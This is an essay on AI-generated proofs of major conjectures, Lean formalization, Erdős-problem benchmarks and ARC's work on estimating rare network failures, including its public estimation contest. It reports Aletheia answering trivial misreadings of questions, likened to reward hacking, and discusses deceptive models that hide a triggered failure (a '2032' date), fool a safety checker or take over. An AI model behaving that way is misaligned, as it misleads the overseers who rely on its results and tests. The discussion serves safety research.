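On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, that an internal model had produced after attempting about 4,000 problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed as a graduate student in 2002. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains the conjecture as a colouring puzzle. Each link in a network has a rule under which the colour of the point at one end determines the colour required at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. For example, if three points form a triangle, only two colours are available,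 and every rule requires the two ends to differ, then the best colouring satisfies two of the three rules.

If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find: guess one point's colour and follow the rules. The conjecture is about networks where some colouring satisfies almost every rule. Call the largest share of rules that any colouring satisfies the network's value. For any two small numbers ε and δ, the conjecture promises a fixed set of colours and an efficient procedure that turns a logical formula into a network such that

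$$\text{satisfiable formula} \Rightarrow \text{value} \ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \text{unsatisfiable formula} \Rightarrow \text{value} \le \delta.$$

Telling the two kinds of network apart is then as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true, and computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do that in general.

People had therefore fixed the statement 24 years in advance, and by 2018 four papers had taken the field about halfway to a proof. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of OpenAI's families and traces which parts of each proof were new. The Unique Games proof uses a central theorem from that 2018 work unchanged. Its main new part is a construction that adds random noise that rarely disturbs honest answers but exposes dishonest ones. Other researchers had proposed more complicated tests for this purpose in 2018 but could not combine them with the rest of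 a proof.

OpenAI named no human authors. According to the company's summary of the model's reasoning, the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a different prompt. If so, nobody asked for this proof, which fits poorly with the forecast's view that people's questions would be the bottleneck. However, the conjecture was already famous, so the model could take it from the literature. The accompanying Lean development has 475 files and proves the full conjecture. It also proves several older theorems that the argument depends on, so a reader doesn't have to rely on the literature for them.

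The same release contains a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, that is enough to store a few counters and positions but not a copy of the input. BPL is the corresponding class for computers that may also flip coins and occasionally give a wrong answer. The theorem means that coin flips don't let a computer solve any more problems when memory is this limited. The best earlier method for removing the coin flips needed nearly (log *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> memory for an input of length *n*.

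The formal statement here needs more care than the three-letter name suggests. The Lean version specifies the type of machine, gives it fresh coin flips at every step and requires it to stop in a reasonable time whatever the flips are. Without that time limit, the definition would describe a possibly larger class of problems. Anyone checking the result has to notice such conditions, but cannot easily learn much else from the code because the names of its definitions and lemmas are scrambled. Xie could read the theorem's statement but could not follow how the Lean proof worked.

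The release also supports the 2024 advice to insist on formal proofs. About half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI published them. Within days, three were withdrawn over a sign error and OpenAI revised fourteen others. Liu helped build a system in which one AI agent flags possible errors in a proof and another checks whether they are real. It found mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI preprints that Liu reports on. In a different paper, it found an error that three leading models had missed over twelve rounds of review.

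### The Riemann hypothesis and two disputed statements

People contributed more directly to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading it at ten seconds a line, without a break, would take more than five years. A version of 76,000 lines followed five days later. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that his computer checks confirmed both versions.

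Nobody had to read either version to accept the result, because Mathlib already contained the statement. Two other proofs from that autumn had no agreed formal statement. In September, OpenAI released a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Lean accepted about 230,000 lines of code, but critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. The problem also differed from the famous version, which has no outside force and for which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof in November.

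The other dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of existence in October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists spent two weeks assessing it. They checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language.

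Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had produced only a weak kind of existence proof, which the problem's official description excludes unless it comes with further properties, such as the mass gap. Both sides could accept every line of the Lean code and still disagree about whether the theorem is the one the prize description asks for. This disagreement was possible even though the problem has a published official description written by leading experts.

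### Aletheia's misread problems

In December 2025, almost a year after the forecast, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that a public database then listed as open. Aletheia works in ordinary language instead of Lean. One part writes a solution, a second looks for flaws and a third revises, until the second part approves the solution or the attempts run out. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what mathematicians found when they graded the answers.

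| | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that graders could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Answers correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Answers correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New full or partial solutions among those 13 | 4 |

The often-quoted 6.5% success rate is 13 out of the 200 gradable answers. Those 13 are just under 2% of the problems attempted. Nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, and Aletheia had openly found five of those there. The experts thought none of the four new solutions was substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

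The misreadings are more troubling for anyone who wants to delegate theoretical work to AI. Of the 63 mathematically correct answers, 50 addressed a question Erdős did not intend, often one with a trivial answer. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to answer the easiest reading, even where an expert would have seen at once that nobody meant it. Feng and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

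Lean does not remove this problem if the ambiguity is already in the question. Khaitan and colleagues rejected two of GPT-5.6's answers that worked only because the researchers' own wording left out conditions. In one question, the wording allowed a number *a* to be zero, in which case the central equation imposed no real condition. The researchers also had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the source. This automatic check had caught errors in earlier drafts, but it passed the files for both rejected answers.

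Erdős's old problems at least come with commentary and experts who know what he meant to ask. Often only the person who wrote a new alignment question could recognize an unintended reading of it, and that person may not have thought of that reading.

### Success rates since then

Aletheia's run used a model from November 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Companies' announcements don't show by how much, because they leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) follows Terence Tao in calling such results "a numerator without a denominator". It adds that outsiders usually don't know what the attempts cost, how much people guided the AI or how much of the solution was already in the literature. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted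 by Zvi).

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with one attempt and $300 for each. Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Where a problem was ambiguous, he used the reading that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. A program accepted only a Lean proof of the exact statement supplied or of its negation. This removed the opportunity Aletheia had to choose an easier question, but people first had to decide exactly what each statement should say.

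A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. One of the five was a 1931 question that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different subsets always have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős believed that the largest member of such a set with *n* members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The model proved that no fixed fraction works. In the main run, it worked on this disproof for 27 hours and spent $405, too much for the result to count towards the official score.

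These figures were soon out of date, because OpenAI's October release included answers to at least two more of the 68. One was a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always get different colours. The other settled Erdős's conjecture that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals have an infinite sum contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length.

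This time OpenAI also said roughly how many problems it attempted, about 4,000. Its 372 families would mean a success rate of about 9% if each family stood for one problem and every manuscript were correct. But the rate depends on the choice of problems. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI created has asked AI companies to publish how they select problems, along with the Lean proofs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

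Models estimate their own chances of solving a problem poorly, but their estimates are still useful. In the study of geometric analysis, GPT-5.6 selected problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it estimated that it would solve 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Its success rate was higher on the problems where it put its chance at 75% or more, where it solved 4 of 17 (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%).

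Trying 1,000 questions from the banks that the forecast recommended would cost $300,000 at $300 each. At GPT-6 Astra's rate on the Erdős problems, the model would answer about 30 of them. Experts had already failed to solve those Erdős problems, so the rate might be much higher on fresh questions, though far more of these might be badly stated. A theorist could spend less by starting with the questions on which the model is most confident.

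### What carries over to alignment

Mathematicians had, in effect, screened these problems before AI attempted them. The problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test had to be expressible in Mathlib's existing terms or with short additions. Lean's developers run a public leaderboard for formal proofs with nearly the same requirement. For *OEIS Open*, an earlier team had Google's Gemini pick 500 of 2,649 integer-sequence conjectures, partly for their suitability for automated proving. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes mathematicians asking what makes Erdős's problems so suitable for AI before they extend the lesson to the rest of mathematics. Most alignment problems would not meet the entry requirements for any of these tests.

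The solved problems had long literatures as well as clear statements. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. The mass gap has no comparable work to build on, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". Alignment theory is closer to the mass gap in this respect. An AI asked to prove that a training method produces honest models would find few partial proofs to complete, and it would rely on definitions whose weak points earlier researchers had not exposed through failed attempts.

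AI is also useful on less famous problems. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents from two companies found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed each other's work. The author chose the questions, selected which results to keep, edited the text and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. This division of labour is close to the forecast, except that the agents handled a long project as well as individual proofs. In the paper on associativity, the author did more, rewriting definitions and lemma statements after GPT-5.6 had supplied the core proof.

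Both papers suggest that the forecast was right to ask for definitions, but that it should have emphasized checking them as much as posing questions. AI can now write a definition of a Nash equilibrium or a probabilistic network in Lean very quickly, and when many projects share a library, many readers share the work of checking its definitions.

Research on programs that read each other's code shows how formal definitions can help with a topic close to alignment. Working out by hand how such programs behave is laborious and error-prone, and gets harder as the programs grow more complex. With the theory in Lean, AI can do much of this work. The cases left unsettled in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* all reduced to one open problem, which is whether a formal system can show, in a proof of limited length, that a given false sentence has no proof within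 that same limit. A theorist can give that question to an AI prover as it stands.

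## How the Alignment Research Center reduced its programme to an estimation problem

Few alignment questions are ready to hand over in this way, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) spent years working towards one that is. In 2024 its aims were still broad. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) starts from "intent alignment", the problem of designing AI systems that try to do what people want. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes the work as combining mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification. ARC hoped to understand a network well enough to verify that it would not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations.

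This left open when an explanation of a network is good enough. ARC first used "surprise accounting", which measures in bits how surprising the network's performance remains given the explanation, plus the surprises within the explanation itself. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, Hilton (2025) admits that it was always confusing why an explanation had to meet that particular standard. In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard, under which an explanation is good if an algorithm can use it to predict a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of compute.

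### Failures too rare to sample

The new standard comes from a plan for safer training, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out. Suppose a company has a program *C* that inspects a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For a model *M* and a distribution *D* of inputs, the chance of a catastrophe is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x))\right].$$

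The company could search for distributions that make this number large while training the model to make it small. This plan has two weaknesses: a sufficiently capable model might fool *C*, and the number may be too small to measure. A company that does a billion test runs will probably never see a failure that happens once in a trillion runs. ARC's estimation work addresses this second weakness.

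Such rare failures matter because they can become common when conditions change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well unless its input shows that the year is 2032. Testers could put later dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might spot the forgery from other details, such as the name of the president. The testers could instead randomize those details, so that a tiny share of the articles is convincing, and estimate from the model's weights how often it would misbehave.

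A simple case shows how much knowledge of a model's structure can save. Suppose that *C* returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds once in a million cases, and that the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Random testing would need about 10<sup>18</sup> trials to find one example. Someone who knows that the three conditions are independent can instead measure each one separately, with about a million trials each, or three million in all, and multiply the results. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, and this estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

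ARC doesn't expect people to read explanations of this kind for large networks. An explanation might be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible, and only an algorithm would use it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a mechanistic algorithm given suitable "advice" can estimate it at least as well with the same amount of compute. A mechanistic algorithm deduces its estimate from the structure of the network, and the advice is data describing structure the algorithm would otherwise miss.

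Advice can correct an algorithm's estimate of how often a circuit outputs true. For example, a small circuit takes three random bits and computes (*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃). Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an algorithm that treats the brackets as independent will estimate that the circuit outputs true 1/16 of the time. The right answer is 1/8, because all three bits have to be 1. The advice "both brackets use *x*₂" would be enough to correct the estimate.

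In the full statement, a network with weights θ takes two inputs, *c* and *x*, and the task is to estimate its average output over random *x* for a given *c*. The principle says that every type of network has an estimator *G*, and every θ has some advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with the following property. For every tolerance ε, *G* costs at most a constant times as much as running the network 1/ε² times, and

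$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

The right-hand side is the error that sampling would make with 1/ε² samples. The input *c* is there to keep the advice from simply containing the answer. If *c* can take a huge number of values, advice of limited length can't list an answer for each of them and has to describe the network more generally.

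The principle also requires *G* to be mechanistic, a word ARC has not formally defined. This requirement is needed to rule out ordinary sampling, which already satisfies the conditions on compute and error. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes *n* bits, nothing in its known structure suggests an average output other than 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because it counts the hundred observed 1s and keeps the default average of 0 for all other inputs. The reason for such extreme caution is that a deceptive model would also behave perfectly on every input its testers tried.

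The principle is not quite a formally stated problem because it leaves the word "mechanistic" undefined, although particular cases of it can be. The random-MLP problem is one, because a method's score on it doesn't depend on whether the method counts as mechanistic.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with cases in which everything is random, since a random network has no learned structure and so needs no advice. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes several of these cases outside neural networks, including counting the ways to make a random logical formula true. ARC's methods roughly matched or beat sampling on most of them, but were further behind on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

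### Cumulant propagation

ARC has published its most complete results on the problem that Wu and colleagues posed, which is to predict the average output of a wide random MLP. With *L* hidden layers, the network computes

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\Big(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi\big(W^{(2)}\,\phi(W^{(1)}x)\big)\cdots\Big),$$

where each *W* is a matrix of random weights and φ replaces every negative number with zero. The quantity to predict is 𝔼[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*X*)] for standard normal inputs *X*. The weights stay fixed while the input varies, so every network has its own answer. Averaging *N* sampled outputs gives a mean squared error of

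$$\frac{\text{variance of a single output}}{N},$$

so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

The method that beats this is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The method never runs the network on an input. It carries a list of cumulants through the network one layer at a time, and the version that stops at second order works like this:

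1. Start with the input. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. If the means form a vector μ and the covariances a matrix Σ, the new ones are *W*μ and *W*Σ*W*<sup>T</sup>.
3. Apply φ. Treat each neuron's input as normally distributed with the mean and variance from step 2, and work out the mean and variance after negative values become zero. For each pair of different neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first one's input is positive and by the same probability for the second.
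4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, then multiply by the last matrix and return the means.

In the first hidden layer of a very wide network, each neuron's input has mean 0 and a variance close to 2. Applying φ changes the mean to 1/√π (about 0.56) and the variance to 1 − 1/π (about 0.68). Each input is positive half the time, so the covariance between any two neurons falls to a quarter of its previous value.

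The errors come from step 3. A neuron's output is never negative, so it can't be normally distributed. The next matrix adds up *n* such outputs with random weights, which makes the sums close to normally distributed again, especially in wide networks. Higher-order versions track some of the remaining departure from a normal distribution. If *K* is the highest order tracked, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*<sup>*K*</sup> as the width grows. The second-order version takes roughly as much computation as running *n* samples, but its error is about 1/*n*² instead of the roughly 1/*n* that sampling would give.

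Storage and computation requirements grow quickly with the order of the cumulants. At a width of 256, a full table of fourth-order cumulants has more than four billion entries. Wu and colleagues found a way to write the highest-order table as a combination of smaller ones, which reduces both storage and running time by a factor of *n*.

ARC described cumulant propagation in 2022, but according to its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), its researchers discovered the details that make the method accurate only because they had set out to beat sampling. One such detail is the separate treatment of variances in step 3. The multiplication rule for covariances is a shortcut that works because the covariance between two different neurons is small in a wide network. A neuron's own variance is not small, so using the shortcut there leaves an error that extra width doesn't remove.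 Wu and colleagues found this correction and a related one by analysing the error mathematically. When they took both out, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method did worse than sampling. The exact target therefore helped even before any automation, because the researchers could see from it that a plausible method was not yet good enough.

### Results for wide networks

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough tolerance ε, the best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in about *n*/ε² operations, where *n* is the width. Sampling needs about *n*²/ε², so the advantage grows in proportion to the width.

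ARC also compared cumulant propagation with sampling on networks 256 numbers wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. With two hidden layers, the best versions of cumulant propagation had about 1,000 times less mean squared error than sampling for the same number of operations. With four, they had roughly 10 to 100 times less. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard technique that spaces the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10. However, cumulant propagation often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize the code for real hardware.

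The results on rare events are closer to the original purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last φ in a network with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that with a typical error under 30%, and it outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

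The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the error of the fourth-order version by 16, while the error of sampling would not grow. To keep the error the same, a network with twice as many layers would also have to be twice as wide, which would require much more computation. ARC believes that some method without this weakness exists, but nobody has found one.

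### From random networks to trained ones

The most serious doubt about the programme is whether any of this carries over to trained networks. A random network can't be deceptive, because nothing has shaped its weights towards any behaviour. Training shapes the weights and can make a few particular high-order cumulants important. A method that drops all cumulants above the fourth order would miss these, however wide the network.

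ARC compares its plan with a proof by induction, which proves a claim for a first case and then shows that if the claim holds for one case, it holds for the next. Every network has random weights before training starts, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice every time training adjusts the weights, so that the estimator stays accurate. ARC considers this step much harder and doesn't yet have it. The comparison explains why the work on random networks is necessary, but it isn't evidence that the rest will succeed, because base cases are often easy to prove even when the inductive step is false.

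Following the training might reveal behaviour that studying the finished network could not. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what running it would show. If a network's weights could hide a behaviour equally well, inspecting them afterwards would be hopeless, but an algorithm that followed the training might still be able to record each piece of structure as it formed. The algorithm should take no more than a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as the training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

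So far the evidence from trained networks is discouraging. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. Some of them take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The smallest of these that ARC analysed in detail has 10 weights and takes two numbers. It is wrong about once in 13,000 cases. ARC derived this error rate from the weights in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs, but for a network with 32 weights ARC only roughly matched sampling.

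One network the researchers studied has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, and used the idea to build by hand a somewhat larger network that is right 99% of the time. But they could not turn this partial understanding into an estimate of the 95.3% figure that competes with sampling. ARC would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough.

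Hilton and a colleague tried to estimate how often small language models, with one to four layers, would predict a particular unlikely word. Their best method based on the models' internal numbers beat plain sampling but did worse than methods that search for inputs likely to produce the word. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding and using structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

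The MLP result also assumes inputs with an exact mathematical description, which nobody has for the messages people send to a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because it reasons that the world's data has not been shaped to deceive a model's testers, as the model itself may have been during training. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on this part.

### Christiano's bet

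Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned in 2026 to run it. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. People would then need a different approach, and would probably have months or years to find it instead of decades. He considers ARC's approach the most promising backup.

The programme's success depends on two assumptions. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation. Mathematicians and physicists usually find one when they look for long enough, and Christiano thinks this assumption is very likely to be true. The second is that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, and he gives this less than even odds. In the comments on the post, he says that ARC cannot yet succeed even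 for the simplest networks and that explaining those in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he expects the next few years of its work to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are personal guesses, but they measure the work by how much it reduces the risk. If they are roughly right, a cut of 0.4 percentage points would be a large effect for the time a small organization puts in.

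Christiano also argues that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months. This is an advantage of the narrower target, because researchers can test whether an estimator competes with sampling on trained networks. ARC could have worked on "explaining neural networks" indefinitely without anyone being able to say that it had failed.

He expects AI to do a growing share of ARC's technical work, and one of the first jobs he advertised was for an automation lead, who would build tools and secure access to models and computing power. But he warns that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop", meaning work optimized to succeed in the short term. In a crisis, people might then struggle to start any ambitious project they had not already made systematic, which is another reason to do the conceptual work first.

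Parts of ARC's agenda are already systematic enough for other researchers to take on. Winer considers the search for new estimators extremely easy to divide up, with one academic extending the MLP work to transformers (the networks behind today's language models) and another taking a problem from physics. ARC has also opened the random-MLP problem to a public contest. Methods can be scored even on the network with 432 weights, because a researcher can add noise to its weights to create many variants and compare a method's average error on them with that of sampling.

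There is no such score for deciding what to estimate. One reader of Christiano's post objected that alignment is a relation between a model and what people want from it, so no analysis of the weights alone can show which differences in behaviour matter. In a separate exchange about chess programs, Christiano explained that an estimator would only answer precise questions, which people would still have to choose, and would never report that a model was trying to do something. If people asked how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something horribly wrong, the estimated probability would rise sharply when a model began to take over. He conceded that this would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

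For that case, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for a different reason than outputs did in training. It is the part of the plan that would stop a model from fooling the program *C*. According to Winer, nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, so an AI has nothing to prove yet.

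## The White-Box Estimation Challenge: AI-assisted work on a formal target

In May 2026, ARC turned its random-MLP problem into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd. ARC mainly wanted methods that work on deep networks, where cumulant propagation breaks down. It also wanted to see what language models could contribute, now that it seemed possible to make progress on some of its core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", or making many changes and keeping those that improve a score. Entrants could use AI as much as they liked and did not have to understand the code it wrote. ARC was unsure whether it could draw general lessons from strong entries produced mostly by AI.

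This situation fits the argument for formal problems almost exactly. People had specified the question, a program could score the answers, and anyone with access to a language model could try.

### The task and the score

Each entry was a program that received a network's weights and estimated the average value of each neuron in the last layer over standard normal inputs. AIcrowd computed reference answers by sampling, using about 15,000 times as much computation as an entry could use. A library called flopscope counted each entry's arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gave no advantage. The sizes and budgets come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

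| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Layers divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2.72 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Main prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network about 65,000 times, so plain sampling was always an option. In Phases 1 and 2, the score for one network was

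$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat Y_i - Y_i\right)^2 \times \max\left(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

where *n* is the width, *Ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the estimate for neuron *i*, *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the reference answer, *C* is the computation used and *B* is the budget. Lower scores are better. The multiplier rewards cheap methods, but using less than a tenth of the budget brings no further reward.

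This formula has an odd consequence for samplers. With *N* samples, the error is *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of a single output, and the cost is *cN*, where *c* is the cost of one run. Above a tenth of the budget, the score is therefore

$$\frac{V}{N} \times \frac{cN}{B} = \frac{Vc}{B},$$

which does not depend on *N*. A sampler can improve its score only by making each sample cheaper or more informative. A method with a systematic error that extra computation does not reduce should spend as little as possible.

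Most of the prize money, $40,000 in Phase 1 and $80,000 in Phase 2, was for the best scores. The rest was for the best algorithmic contribution, which ARC would choose. The public leaderboard used 50 networks, but AIcrowd decided to rank entries for prizes only by re-running them on newly generated networks. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and one participant's forum post gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners. Neither the final rankings nor an assessment by ARC seems to have appeared by early December, so the evidence so far is the public leaderboards and participants' accounts of their own entries.

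### Sampling's lead in Phase 1

In the warm-up, the best entries were mostly variants of third-order cumulant propagation, combined with small trained networks that took the cumulants as inputs. Phase 1 then made the target networks four times as deep. ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic, but AIcrowd reported that the best entries in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

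Depth was the main reason. A participant who posts as jamesrahenry sorted the methods from 53 forum topics, with AI help, in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026). Errors and scores in the contest are tiny, so they are given here in units of 10<sup>−8</sup>. The simplest cumulant-style methods, which track only means and covariances, could not get their error below about 86 to 93, however much computation they used. Higher-order methods did not solve the problem. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32, where the method also became unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

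One entrant, hyojun_kwon, traced the problem to the estimated means. In these networks, an error in a neuron's estimated mean passes to the next layer at almost its full size, so errors accumulate across all 32 layers. Correcting them at intermediate layers often makes the result worse because the errors of different layers partly cancel. Another entrant, trim_qewas, replaced a tuned method's estimated variances with the true ones and found that the method's final answer became 8.5 times worse.

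The leading samplers used carefully chosen inputs. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles the output, so a formula can average exactly over the input's length, and only its direction needs sampling. Several teams replaced random directions with 66,048 fixed ones: 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction. Any two lines from different sets meet at the same angle, which spreads the directions very evenly. Team Puffi measured about 2.4 times as much error with plain random inputs as with 128 of these sets. The teams also saved computation by skipping neurons that almost always output zero.

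Others tried to avoid sampling altogether. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, which lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, Pepper (2026) trained a network to carry cumulants from layer to layer. Team Puffi also entered a cumulant-style method. Both scored worse than plain sampling, according to figures in jamesrahenry's 18 August 2026 update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*.

| Phase 1 method | Error (10<sup>−8</sup>) | Score (10<sup>−8</sup>) |
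|---|---|---|
| Pepper's trained method, without sampling | 1,500 | 195 |
| Team Puffi's cumulant-style method, without sampling | 266 | 165 |
| Plain sampling with the full budget | 65 | 65 |
| Chosen directions (pranay212) | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Chosen directions with a cumulant-style correction (Team Puffi) | 18.9 | 9.1 |
| Leader of the public board, undocumented | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Mechanistic ideas did help Team Puffi's better entry. It used a cumulant-style calculation up to the ninth layer to estimate how far off its sampled averages were at that layer, then used that estimate to correct the final averages. This cut the error by 17.6% in a test on 50 networks.

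The contest also produced theorems. An entrant called kaileh57 proved that, for an idealized network of infinite width, no other fixed set of at most 66,048 directions could do more than about 0.02% better, as long as no direction gets a negative weight. The leader's error was about five times lower than that of entries using these directions, so the improvement probably came from something else. jamesrahenry suspects that the leader weights the directions differently for each network. Other entrants had shown that this could reduce the error by about that much if the weights were chosen using the right answers, but they had not found a way to choose them without those answers.

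ARC's expectation was about the best possible methods, so sampling's lead after Phase 1, which lasted about two months, does not refute it. An experiment by trim_qewas even supports ARC. A cumulant-style calculation scored 5.5, better than any documented entry, when given the true means and covariances at every layer. It scored 0.8, better than the leader, when also given each neuron's true third- and fourth-order cumulants. Nobody knows how to obtain such accurate values from the weights within the budget, but the experiment suggests that the difficulty is in calculating the cumulants, at least for random networks.

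### An entry made almost wholly by AI

AI did much of the entrants' work. All 14 write-ups that jamesrahenry added in August disclosed AI assistance under human direction. One entrant, andrei_bulzan, submitted an 82-page report without having edited a line of code in the usual editor. The report warns that AI agents working in loops get stuck on small improvements, and suggests that many teams may have arrived at similar methods because they used similar models.

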